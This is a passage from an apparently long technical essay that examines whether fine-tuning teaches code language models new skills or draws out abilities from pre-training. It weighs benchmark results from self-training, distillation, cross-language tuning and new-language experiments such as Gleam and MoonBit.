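Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that larger and better base models benefit more from tuning. They based this on comparisons between models of different sizes, but those comparisons did not include code. In their curves for mathematics, Llama-3-8B gains about 13 points between 100 and 1,000 examples, and Llama-3-70B gains about 15. As a share of the starting score, the smaller model gains more, 37 per cent against 29. Whether the larger model benefits more therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as a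 percentage.

The choice of training data may also explain why Llama-3-8B improved so slowly on code. On mathematics, ten times more data raised the same model's score by 35 per cent in relative terms. The mathematics training and test problems came from the same collection, whereas the programming exercises used for training came from a different source than HumanEval+.

In a much larger experiment, *OpenCodeInstruct*, Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tuned several base models on 5 million Python exercises with solutions written by a strong code model. Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.2 per cent on HumanEval+, compared with 62.8 for Meta's own instruct version. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had far more code in its earlier training, reached 84.1, the same score as its own instruct version. On this benchmark, then, the model with less earlier training on code benefited more from the new data.

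Weak pre-training held models back on harder problems. The smallest Llama model in the experiment, with 1 billion weights, scored 4.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench after tuning on the 5 million exercises, against 4.5 for Meta's instruct version. A Qwen coding model of similar size scored 25.7 after the same tuning, against 14.6 for its instruct version. If tuning taught programming from scratch, 5 million exercises should have helped the small Llama model more. The skill a model gains in tuning seems to depend heavily on what it learned in pre-training.

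### How far the curve can go

The power law cannot hold without limit, since no score can exceed 100 per cent. The mathematics curve for Llama-3-8B would pass that mark at about 280,000 examples. Extending the code curves also gives an implausible result: Llama-2-7B would overtake Llama-3-8B at about 350 million examples, only because its curve is steeper at the low end. The formula also gives a score of zero for no examples, although an untuned model can solve some problems. It is best treated as a summary of the results between 100 and 10,000 examples. Even in that range, the curve for Llama-3-8B is so flat that a logarithm, which adds a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in examples, would look almost the same.

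The curve also poorly predicts results with other datasets. For 5 million examples, it gives Llama-3-8B about 52 per cent on HumanEval+, some 20 points less than Ahmad and colleagues got from the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B with their own data. A flat curve may therefore show the limits of one dataset rather than of tuning in general.

Other experiments on code differ on whether the gains slow as training data grows. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the success rate of a model trained to fix software problems over many steps rose from 6.2 to 57.8 per cent as the training set grew to 60,000 examples, but the gains began to level off after 48,000. In *SWE-Dev* (2025), a 7-billion-weight model trained on similar work improved from 13.0 per cent with 574 examples to 22.8 with 16,639, with no sign of levelling off. Larger models in that study gained more from extra data, contrary to the pattern on HumanEval+.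 *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports continued gains well beyond 31,600 examples, with dips and jumps.

### The evidence from competition problems

Short exercises like those in HumanEval+ leave little room for new skills to show. Competition problems are a better test because they often require an algorithm that the programmer has to work out. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, tuned Qwen2.5 models on 737,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, each including the reasoning that led to the code. They found that a small amount of data could get a model to reason at length, but that the best coding scores took a large dataset. Their LiveCodeBench results include three models that different teams made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

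| Tuned model | Examples | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B | 17,000 | 80.6 | 30.3 | 2.4 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 114,000 | 97.0 | 65.2 | 22.8 |
| OCR-Qwen-32B-Instruct | 737,000 | 98.4 | 77.2 | 30.4 |

The datasets differ in content as well as size (the two smaller ones were not limited to code), so size is not the only cause. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the error analysis. The smallest set was enough for most easy problems, and the larger ones mattered most for medium and hard problems. If the model had only needed to learn how to present its reasoning, it should have improved on hard problems with fewer examples.

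This improvement slowed as well. In a follow-up, *OpenCodeReasoning-II*, Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) raised the number of Python solutions to 1.4 million and added 1.2 million in C++. The 7-billion-weight model improved from 51.3 to 55.2 per cent on the Python version of LiveCodeBench, but the 14-billion model stayed at 59.4 and the 32-billion model moved only from 61.7 to 62.1. One possible reason is a shortage of new problems, since the solutions answered only about 34,000 distinct questions. *X-Coder* (2026) supports this explanation. With the total held at 64,000 solutions, training on one solution each for 64,000 tasks worked better than four each for 16,000, which worked better than eight each for 8,000.

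The strongest evidence for new skills comes from Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They tuned a 30-billion-weight Nemotron model on 1.2 million solutions, with reasoning, from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Tuning raised the Nemotron model's success rate on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition problems, from 17.6 to 70.7 per cent. On the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, its score for a single attempt rose from 130 to 280 out of 600, and reinforcement learning then added 11 points.

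Ficek and colleagues also measured what each model could do with 200 attempts, keeping the best result on each part of each problem:

| Nemotron model | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 130 | 272 |
| After tuning and reinforcement learning | 291 | 461 |

If the training had only made existing ability more reliable, the gap between the trained and original models should have narrowed with more attempts, as it did for Code Llama on HumanEval. Here it grew from 161 points to 189, and the trained model did better with one attempt than the original with 200. The original might have caught up if given thousands of attempts, but a model that needs that many cannot solve these problems in any practical sense, so it is reasonable to call the result a new skill.

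The same project produced a result more favourable to the elicitation view. Ficek and colleagues tuned a much larger Nemotron model, which had 550 billion weights and had already been through extensive post-training, on about 478,000 solutions. It gained only 5.2 percentage points on the Olympiad problems and 1.9 on LiveCodeBench Pro. However, it had less training than the small model, with one pass through the data instead of three. It also started at 72.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, above the 69.5 scored by the model that wrote its training solutions. A strong model may gain little from tuning because it has little left to learn from the examples used, and it might gain more from others.

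### Lambert's criticism and the reply

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also objects to the hypothesis, arguing that the LIMA experiment mainly tested style, which was the focus of academic work on post-training at the time. A few thousand examples can greatly change how a model answers and raise its scores in chat comparisons, but these gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. He says this is why Meta would not train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone.

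Lambert accepts Raghavendra and colleagues' evidence that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new and often safer to assume the model was exposed to it in pre-training. He also thinks eliciting abilities is far more efficient than teaching them. In one case he cites, models kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples from a mathematics dataset, but most of the gain came early, which he takes as support for elicitation.

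Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both critics that the hypothesis has to name a target score. The code curve for Llama-3-8B illustrates this, although it measures the number of tuning examples rather than program length. The model reaches 33 per cent with 100 examples, 40 per cent with about 9,000 and 50 per cent with roughly 1.6 million. Whether "a few examples are enough" for this model therefore depends on the target score.

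The reply is sound, but it requires supporters to choose the target score before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can always pick one that is easy to reach. The score of the developer's own instruct model would be a fair choice. In the OpenCodeInstruct experiments, Llama-3.1-8B passed Meta's instruct version on MBPP after tuning on 500,000 examples, which few people would call a small set.

One of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own measurements also supports the critics' view. None of the programs they tried brought the pre-trained version of SmolLM3 above 58.4 per cent on GSM8K, whereas the post-trained version reached 82.8 per cent. Post-training thus raised the best score they could find and made good scores easier to reach. However, it included GSM8K's practice problems, which may account for part of the gain.

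### The intermediate view

Much of this evidence fits an intermediate view, in which a model gets its facts mostly from pre-training and gets better at applying them in post-training. A code model would learn the order of the arguments of `re.sub` from the many files that use it. Tuning would make it better at noticing when a request needs that function and at combining it correctly with other steps. Combining steps was a weakness of Codex, which could write single text operations but often failed to chain them.

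Raghavendra and colleagues tested something close to this with news. They wrote down 100 events from after March 2023, where Llama-3-8B's training data ends, and two questions about each. One asked for the fact itself, such as which artist had the most streams on Spotify in 2023. The other needed a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They compared the base model with a copy tuned on two-step questions that contained no recent news, and gave both models the events in several ways:

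| How the model got the news | Base: direct questions | Base: two-step questions | Tuned: direct questions | Tuned: two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Continued pre-training on the events | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Tuning on the direct questions with answers | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| The event included in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The results for continued pre-training fit the intermediate view best. Both models could recall about a third of the new facts, but the tuned one answered more than twice as many two-step questions. Some of this advantage came from format. The base model answered only half of the direct questions even with the event in the prompt, so it evidently had trouble answering questions at all. With the event in the prompt, a copy tuned on LIMA's chat examples answered 48 two-step questions correctly, compared with 34 for the base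 model and 71 for the model tuned on two-step questions. General practice in answering questions therefore accounts for some of the gain, but practice with two-step reasoning seems to account for more.

Tuning on questions and answers taught the models new facts, and did so more effectively than continued pre-training on such a small amount of text. This result, in the third row of the table, is why the intermediate view includes the word "mostly".

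There is similar evidence from code. In the first OpenCodeReasoning study, Ahmad and colleagues tuned one copy of a 14-billion-weight model on 151,000 solutions that passed their tests and another on the same number that failed. The copy trained on failed solutions scored higher on LiveCodeBench, 52.3 per cent against 47.0. The failed solutions came from harder problems, and the researchers suggest that a model can benefit from a stronger model's attempts at these problems even when the final program is wrong. A faulty program is a poor source of facts, but the reasoning behind it can show how to approach a difficult problem.

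In a later summary of this work, Raghavendra similarly writes that a small amount of tuning gives a base model the habit of reasoning in steps, though its reasoning is often wrong. More tuning improves the reasoning further, but each additional gain takes a lot of tuning. Raghavendra also concedes that many abilities are hidden in the base model, which makes it hard to say whether the model had learned them before tuning.

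The elicitation view and the intermediate view both imply that ordinary instruction tuning will not teach a model the function names of a library released after pre-training. Only the intermediate view predicts that, once the documentation is in the prompt, the tuned model will use it much better than the base model, especially in programs that combine several unfamiliar functions.

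## Gains from tuning data that contain little new knowledge

The largest tuning sets in the previous section contained solutions by stronger models, so a model that improved may have gained new programming knowledge from them. Researchers have also tuned models on data that could supply little such knowledge, either programs in a different language from the one tested or programs that the models wrote themselves. If scores still rise, the model probably already had most of the knowledge it needed.

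### How much of the gap comes from the prompt

Instruct models usually score higher than their base models, but the gap can differ widely between similar tests. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, measured both versions of five open models on HumanEval+ and on MBPP+, which adds tests to MBPP in the same way. These are the percentages solved at the first attempt:

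| Model | HumanEval+, base | HumanEval+, instruct | MBPP+, base | MBPP+, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67.1 | 81.1 | 66.1 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 39.6 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 28.0 | 62.8 | 49.2 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.3 | 54.9 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 1.8 | 31.7 | 43.9 | 45.8 |

Both benchmarks ask for short Python functions, but Qwen2.5-Coder's scores before and after post-training differ by 14 points on HumanEval and by less than a point on the other. If post-training had made the model much better at Python generally, both scores should have risen substantially. About 13 of the 14 points may therefore come from something narrower, such as the form of the prompt or tuning data that resembled HumanEval.

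The Code Llama result looks like a measurement error. A base model that solves 44 per cent of MBPP+ should solve more than 2 per cent of HumanEval+, and the 13-billion-weight Code Llama base model solved 36 per cent of the original HumanEval in other tests. When Sivapiran and Uddin tuned the model on its own programs, it rose to 47.9 per cent on MBPP+, above the instruct version, but stayed near 1 per cent on HumanEval+. A faulty prompt, or a fault in extracting the code from the output, would explain this better than the fundamental limitations they infer from such low scores.

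Prompts favour instruct models by presenting each problem in the form those models were trained on. Chan and colleagues point out that the marker that opens an instruct model's response always came before a successful answer in training, so it signals that a correct answer should follow. A base model gets no such signal. It may also surround a correct answer with other text, which makes its score depend on how the evaluator extracts the answer. For this reason, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) describes using a small second model to find the final answer in a base model's output, without seeing the question, so that it could not influence the answer.

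Solved examples in the prompt can close much of the gap between base and tuned models. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points on sets of reasoning questions. The base model still used the requested layout of numbered steps at most 22 per cent of the time. The sets had only 50 questions each and did not involve code, but the results show that a base model can reach a correct answer without presenting it as asked.

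Some coding tasks favour the base model. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base and instruct versions from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families. Instruct models were generally better at completing a function from a written description, but most were worse at filling in missing code in the middle of a program. The smallest DeepSeek-Coder instruct model scored 61 per cent lower than its base version on one infilling test. A difference on a single benchmark therefore reflects both how well the task suits each model and how well each can program.

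### Tuning on one language and testing on others

Zan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Programming Languages Boost Each Other via Instruction Tuning?*, tuned separate copies of StarCoder, an open code model with 7 billion weights, on eight languages. Each copy trained on about 9,000 exercises in one language. To make them, the researchers took Python exercises from a public collection and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turn them into harder exercises in the target language. HTML only marks up web pages and has no loops or functions, so GPT-3.5 wrote entirely new exercises for it. Zan and colleagues then tested the tuned models, called CodeM, on versions of HumanEval in seven languages, with one answer per problem:

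| Test language | StarCoder | Tuned on HTML | Tuned on the test language | Gain from HTML as a share of gain from the test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 26.8 | 31.7 | 38.4 | 42% |
| JavaScript | 24.4 | 33.5 | 40.2 | 58% |
| TypeScript | 28.6 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 43% |
| C | 24.7 | 25.9 | 32.1 | 17% |
| C++ | 25.6 | 28.7 | 39.0 | 23% |
| Java | 23.2 | 38.4 | 37.8 | 104% |
| Go | 24.4 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 46% |

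The HTML-tuned model solved 25 more Java problems than StarCoder and one more than the Java-tuned model, even though HTML exercises cannot have taught it Java. Zan and colleagues conjecture that tuning mainly brought out abilities StarCoder already had, such as understanding a request and following instructions, and added little new knowledge.

Java is the exception, however. Before tuning, StarCoder scored lowest on Java, and seven of the eight single-language models improved on that score by more than 11 points. This suggests that the base model had a general problem with the Java test, perhaps with the form of the prompt. Zan and colleagues report no scores for StarCoder with solved examples in its prompt, which would have shown whether the form of the prompt was the cause. Averaged over the seven languages, tuning on HTML added 5.9 points and tuning on the test language added 11.4. About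 half the gain from tuning on the test language therefore needed no training on that language, or on any language with loops and functions. The rest may come from knowledge of the language, practice with algorithms, or examples that look more like the test.

Another model, trained on 9,000 exercises spread over all eight languages (roughly 1,200 each), solved 43.3 per cent of the Python problems, more than the model trained on about 9,000 Python exercises. It also did slightly better on Java than the Java-tuned model, but slightly worse on JavaScript, C++ and Go than the models tuned on those languages. For these short problems, extra exercises in the test language added little or nothing beyond the first thousand or so.

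A larger experiment showed a bigger advantage for the language used in training. Zan and colleagues tuned the 15-billion-weight StarCoder on 108,000 Python exercises. Its Python score rose 31.7 points, from 32.9 to 64.6, and its scores in the other six languages rose an average of 13.3 points. The exercises could not have taught the model the syntax of Java or Go, but they could have taught it algorithms, which would help in every language because the seven tests are translations of the same problems. Only the HTML experiment largely excludes this explanation, and its gains were smaller.

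### Tuning on programs the base model wrote

Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, had a base model write its own tuning data. They started with 250,000 well-documented Python functions from public repositories. The model listed the programming concepts in each function. For the `slugify` function shown earlier, it might list regular expressions and text clean-up. The model then invented a new task around those concepts, such as hiding the phone numbers in a message, and wrote several answers, each with its own tests. Wei and colleagues ran the tests and kept one passing answer per task. A prompt with 21 worked examples showed the model how to list concepts and invent tasks.

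They used CodeQwen1.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, to generate 74,000 pairs of tasks and answers and then tuned the same model on them. The table compares it with the untuned model and with Alibaba's own chat version, whose tuning data is not public:

| Benchmark | Base | Tuned on its own programs | Alibaba's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 45.7 | 67.1 | 77.7 |
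| MBPP+ (short functions) | 60.2 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| EvoEval (altered HumanEval problems) | 36.2 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 21.8 | 23.4 | 25.0 |
| ClassEval (whole classes) | 23.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| DS-1000 (data science libraries) | 32.4 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| CanItEdit (changes to existing code) | 38.4 | 39.0 | 39.9 |

On most of these tests, tuning on data with no answers from people or stronger models produced at least half of the improvement that Alibaba achieved, which is good evidence for elicitation. A copy of the model tuned on OctoPack, a carefully filtered set of real code changes with the programmers' descriptions, did far worse on HumanEval+, scoring only 50.6 per cent. This human-written data probably contained more that was new to the model, but it helped less.

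The gains are small on contest problems and code editing, but so are those of Alibaba's chat version. The data science questions, which depend heavily on knowing libraries, are more informative. On these, tuning on self-written data produced less than half of the improvement that Alibaba's version showed. On the questions about PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the base model scored about 24 per cent, the self-tuned model 33 and the chat version 53. Alibaba's data may have included library knowledge that the base model lacked, or simply more data science exercises, of which Wei and colleagues' set contained few.

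The method also worked for four other base models in Wei and colleagues' study, with 3 to 33 billion weights. Llama-3-8B, for example, rose from 29.3 to 42.7 per cent on HumanEval+. Sivapiran and Uddin adapted the method and got a similar result for that model, which rose from 32.3 to 42.1 after supervised tuning. They found much less improvement in other models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained less than two points, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B lost three. Training on self-written programs can therefore bring out a lot of ability, but not reliably.

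### What the tests add

The answers in Wei and colleagues' data came from the base model, but the choice among them did not. Running a program shows whether it works, which the model may not have known. A critic could say that the model learned from the test results. To measure this effect, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller set of tasks and different rules for choosing the answers:

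| Answers used for tuning | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.7 |
| Only answers that failed their tests | 57.9 |
| Random answers, about 24% of which passed | 61.6 |
| Only answers that passed | 65.2 |

Tuning on randomly chosen answers raised the score by 15.9 points, compared with 19.5 for answers that passed the tests and 12.2 for answers that failed. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the test results. The model wrote the tests itself, and some were probably wrong, so some of the "failed" answers may have been correct. But the failed answers were surely worse on average than the passing ones, and tuning on them still improved the model a great deal.

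The tests provide little information. If each answer has a 24 per cent chance of passing, learning that it passed provides about log₂(1/0.24), or two bits. For the 15,600 tasks in this experiment, that comes to roughly four kilobytes. The tests raised the final score by 3.6 points, but four kilobytes is far too little information to teach a model Python.

In other settings, the choice of answers matters more. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports on a model trained repeatedly on its own game programs. The researchers kept only programs that a game engine could launch, and the gains built up from round to round. This check gave better results than a looser one, even with a quarter as many generated programs. Writing a whole game leaves more room for errors than writing a short function, so a program picked at random is probably less useful as an example.

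### Tuning on unfiltered samples

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, left out the tests altogether. They gave a model about 10,000 contest problems, took one answer to each and tuned the model on those answers. They discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs. No stronger model, human solution or test result entered the data. They then tested six models on LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025:

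| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct's success rate on hard problems rose from 18.3 to 33.6 per cent on the first attempt, and from 31.1 to 54.1 per cent within five attempts. This result shows that improvement on hard problems, which the previous section treated as a possible sign of new skill, can also come from ability the model already has.

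Zhang and colleagues' explanation of how a model can learn from its own unchecked answers starts with temperature. Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely. At some points in a program, which the paper calls locks, only one token is right. After `title.lower`, for instance, the model should write an opening bracket. At other points, called forks, several choices are reasonable, such as starting a function with a loop or a recursive call. Raising the temperature gives more variety at forks but causes more errors at locks, while at a low temperature the model tries the same approach every time.

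The researchers sampled the answers at a chosen temperature but usually allowed only the most likely tokens at each point. Tuning on these answers teaches the model to give the excluded tokens less probability. Small changes of this kind matter over a whole program. Suppose a program has 200 points where only one token is right, and at each one the right token has a probability of 0.99 while 100 wrong tokens share the rest equally. The model gets all 200 right only 13 per cent of the time. If it keeps only the ten most likely tokens at each point, the right one's probability rises to about 0.999, and the model gets all 200 right 83 per cent of the time.

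Users can also exclude unlikely tokens when they run a model, without any tuning, but the same setting then applies to both locks and forks. Zhang and colleagues argue that tuning changes the two differently, making locks safe enough for the model to run at a higher temperature, which gives more variety at forks. When they varied the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its score stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 per cent. The tuned version scored 11.8 points above the best of these.

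Another experiment used deliberately bad data, generated by sampling at a temperature of 2 without excluding any tokens. About 62 per cent of the answers contained no usable code, and many turned into a mixture of languages halfway through. Tuning on this data still raised the model's score from 42.4 to 48.1 per cent, provided that the tuned model excluded unlikely tokens when it answered. Such data could not teach a new algorithm, so the gain must come from a change in how the model uses what it had already learned.

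Another experiment gave the opposite result for unfiltered data. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tuned Qwen3-4B on its own answers to about 9,000 coding questions, and its LiveCodeBench scores fell. They then had the same model judge its answers, checking in each round whether it could reconstruct the question from the answer, whether the facts were right and whether the solution was correct. When the model wrote eight answers per question and only those that passed all five rounds were kept, tuning on them raised its score from 45.1 to 49.0 per cent on one set of LiveCodeBench problems and from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent on a later set.

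The sampling temperature may explain the disagreement. Lee and Liang sampled at 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues searched over settings and got the best results at 2.0 with only the ten most likely tokens allowed. The two groups also used different versions of Qwen3-4B. Either way, Lee and Liang's result helps answer the objection about filtering, because their filter used no test results or other outside judgments. The model could apparently recognise some good solutions that it did not reliably produce.

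All six of Zhang and colleagues' models, and Lee and Liang's, had already gone through post-training. The results show that a finished model can contain unused ability, but that ability could have come from earlier instruction tuning or reinforcement learning rather than pre-training. SelfCodeAlign is better evidence on this point because it starts from base models.

"Self-distillation" can also mean a method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra information, such as a correct solution. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a version of this method whose published coding gains came from testing on the problems used in training. On new problems, three models' scores fell by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning improved all three. These results do not count against Zhang and colleagues'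 simpler method, which uses no extra information.

### What a stronger model's answers add

GPT-3.5 wrote the exercises and answers for CodeM, so the tuned models might have learned programming from a stronger model. The same doubt applies to many well-known code models of 2023, including WizardCoder, for which ChatGPT rewrote exercises into harder ones, and Magicoder, for which it invented exercises inspired by pieces of real code. Those models' high scores therefore cannot show that tuning only brings out existing knowledge. SelfCodeAlign and simple self-distillation avoid the problem by using no stronger model.

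Wei and colleagues compared the approaches directly by tuning CodeQwen1.5-7B on 74,000 examples of each kind:

| Source of the examples | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|
| WizardCoder's method, with GPT-3.5 | 59.1 |
| Magicoder's method, with GPT-3.5 | 61.6 |
| SelfCodeAlign's tasks, answered by GPT-4o | 65.9 |
| SelfCodeAlign's tasks, answered by the model itself | 67.1 |

The last two rows use the same tasks, and answers from the stronger model, GPT-4o, did not help more than the tuned model's own. However, only the tuned model's answers had been filtered with the tests. In the smaller experiment, its unfiltered answers gave 61.6 per cent, so GPT-4o's answers may have raised the score by a few points more when neither set was filtered.

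Weaker models benefited from data written by a much stronger model. Wei and colleagues had five base models generate data from the same code, then tuned the models on their own and one another's data. StarCoder2-3B, the weakest, rose from 27.4 to 35.4 per cent on HumanEval+ with its own data and to 42.1 per cent with data from DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Because the larger model wrote both the tasks and the solutions, the extra 6.7 points could reflect new knowledge, or better tasks and clearer solutions. When the other model was only slightly stronger, the model being tuned did better with its own data.

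The elicitation view does not easily explain why CodeQwen1.5-7B gained 19.5 points from its own data but only 3.1 from data by StarCoder2-3B, a weaker model. The answers in both sets had passed their tests, so if tuning taught only the form of an answer, the two sets should have worked about equally well. The weaker model's examples may have been too easy, or may have taught CodeQwen to write more like a weaker programmer. In either case, the content of the examples mattered as well as their format.

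### Why one attempt is not enough

Pass@1, the rate of success on the first attempt, should rise whether tuning teaches a model to program or brings out what it learned in pre-training. CodeM and SelfCodeAlign report only pass@1, so neither result alone shows which is happening. Their case for elicitation depends on what the tuning data contained.

A small experiment shows why more attempts matter. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, used a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model that had learned to write programs in a small language for editing text. The model saw two examples of an edit and had to write a program that also worked on other inputs. In each of two further rounds, Strozzi tuned it on its own programs that passed an exact check:

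| Tasks | pass@8 before | pass@8 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 46.0 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder | 38.0 | 46.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

In all four training runs, the further-trained model did better than the earlier one with eight attempts but worse with 64. Self-training made some rare solutions common but made others harder to find. In this case, even a perfect filter did not extend what the model could solve. The experiment used only one model and one small language, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, but it shows that a clear gain with a few attempts can hide a loss with many.

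In Zhang and colleagues' results, by contrast, all four Qwen models gained more at five attempts than at one. By the test described earlier, a gain that grows with more attempts suggests a new ability, yet the data contained nothing from which the models could have learned one. With few attempts, the gain can evidently grow just because tuning makes a model's attempts more varied. It may still disappear at 64 or 100 attempts, but Zhang and colleagues did not report results for those numbers. This also makes the Olympiad result in the previous section slightly less conclusive, although it used 200 attempts and a much stronger model's solutions.

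Codex-S, the tuned version of the original Codex, is an early example of tuning helping more when a model gets many attempts at a problem. Chen and colleagues found that, averaged across model sizes, tuning raised the pass rate by 6.5 points with one attempt (pass@1) and by 15.1 points with 100 (pass@100). The largest model showed the opposite pattern, gaining about nine points with one attempt but only about five with 100, from 72.3 to 77.5 per cent, so the smaller models must have gained more than 15 points on average with 100 attempts.

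The choice of training problems may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues kept only problems that the largest Codex model could solve, and they used the same set for the smaller models, some of which probably could not solve many of them. The solutions were also written by people rather than by the models. The smaller models may therefore have learned new skills when they were tuned into Codex-S, while the largest mostly became more reliable at using skills it already had.

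## Programming languages missing from pre-training

SelfCodeAlign and similar experiments tuned models on data that mostly contained what the models already knew. Researchers can also do the reverse and train a model on a programming language that pre-training left out. If the model cannot write the language before a stage of training but can afterwards, it must have learned the language during that stage.

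Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, ran this test with two new languages. Gleam, a functional language for programs that do many things at once, reached version 1 in March 2024. The compiler for MoonBit, a general-purpose language aimed at cloud computing, came out in December 2024. The training data cut-off is known for four of the six models in the study, and the latest is March 2024. Before then, GitHub had only 560 Gleam repositories and seven MoonBit ones, compared with over 21 million for Python by July 2025. The models' training data are not public and may include a little Gleam, but they cannot include much. Giagnorio et al. therefore call both languages "no-resource".

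This Gleam function counts the positive numbers in a list:

```gleam
pub fn count_positive(numbers: List(Int)) -> Int {
  case numbers {
    [] -> 0
    [first, ..rest] if first > 0 -> 1 + count_positive(rest)
    [_, ..rest] -> count_positive(rest)
  }
}
```

The algorithm is simple enough that any code model could write it in Python. But Gleam has no loops and no `return` statement, and it uses `case` where most languages use `if` and `else`. A model that writes Gleam as if it were Python or Java will produce code that the compiler rejects.

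### What untrained models could write

Giagnorio and colleagues translated 154 HumanEval problems and 355 MBPP problems into both languages. They also built a harder benchmark, McEval-Hard, from 227 of the most difficult problems in McEval, a newer collection that covers 40 languages. Gleam's creator checked 50 of the translated problems and found no major faults. As in the original HumanEval, each prompt includes the function's first line. These are the first-attempt scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, averaged over ten runs:

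| Benchmark | Python | Racket | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.61 | 68.12 | 6.49 | 11.04 |
| MBPP | 83.32 | 57.27 | 9.83 | 17.80 |
| McEval-Hard | 70.57 | 33.00 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The other three instruct models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Qwen3-32B, did about as badly. Scores on the two new languages ranged from 0 to 20 per cent and averaged 9, compared with 79 for Python and Java. The average was 62 for five low-resource languages, which have some public code but far less than Python. Racket has only about eight times as many repositories as Gleam, so a modest amount of code in pre-training seems to raise scores a lot.

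Most of the successes need no knowledge of the new language. One MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a cube, and `return l * l * l;` is a correct answer in MoonBit, Java and Rust. On McEval-Hard, where code written for another language rarely happens to work, no model scored above about 1 per cent.

The failures also point to missing knowledge. In Python and most of the low-resource languages, syntax errors typically caused less than 10 per cent of failures. In Gleam and MoonBit, they caused about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90 per cent of o3-mini's. The models could presumably have solved many of these problems in Python, so they lacked knowledge of the languages rather than of the algorithms. All four models had had extensive post-training, which evidently cannot make up for a language missing from the pre-training data.

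### Teaching the language

Giagnorio and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge through prompting and training. They added either five similar examples or passages from the language's documentation to the prompt. They also fine-tuned instruct models on functions paired with their descriptions, and continued the pre-training of base models on whole code files and the official documentation. Both kinds of training used rank-16 LoRA and made five passes through the data.

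They later added a more generous prompt, a manual that covered every feature needed for the benchmark problems. GPT-4.1 summarised the relevant documentation, and two of the researchers checked the result. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

| Model and method | Gleam: HumanEval | Gleam: MBPP | Gleam: McEval-Hard | MoonBit: HumanEval | MoonBit: MBPP | MoonBit: McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
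| Instruct, no help | 6.49 | 9.83 | 0.40 | 11.04 | 17.80 | 0.88 |
| Instruct, manual in the prompt | 15.58 | 25.07 | 1.76 | 32.47 | 39.44 | 6.61 |
| Instruct, fine-tuned | 24.74 | 34.03 | 3.04 | 34.74 | 37.38 | 10.93 |
| Base, continued pre-training | 32.99 | 47.35 | 12.47 | 41.62 | 44.76 | 25.86 |

Continued pre-training gave the best score in every column, but it also used far more data than fine-tuning: 28.3 million tokens against 3.6 million for Gleam, and 13.7 million against 0.5 million for MoonBit. Giagnorio and colleagues attribute the gap in scores to this difference, which arose because fine-tuning could use only functions that came with a description. The two methods also started from different models. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of the idea that models learn facts from next-token training and how to respond from tuning. A fair test would train the same model on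 the same functions, once as plain files and once as requests with answers.

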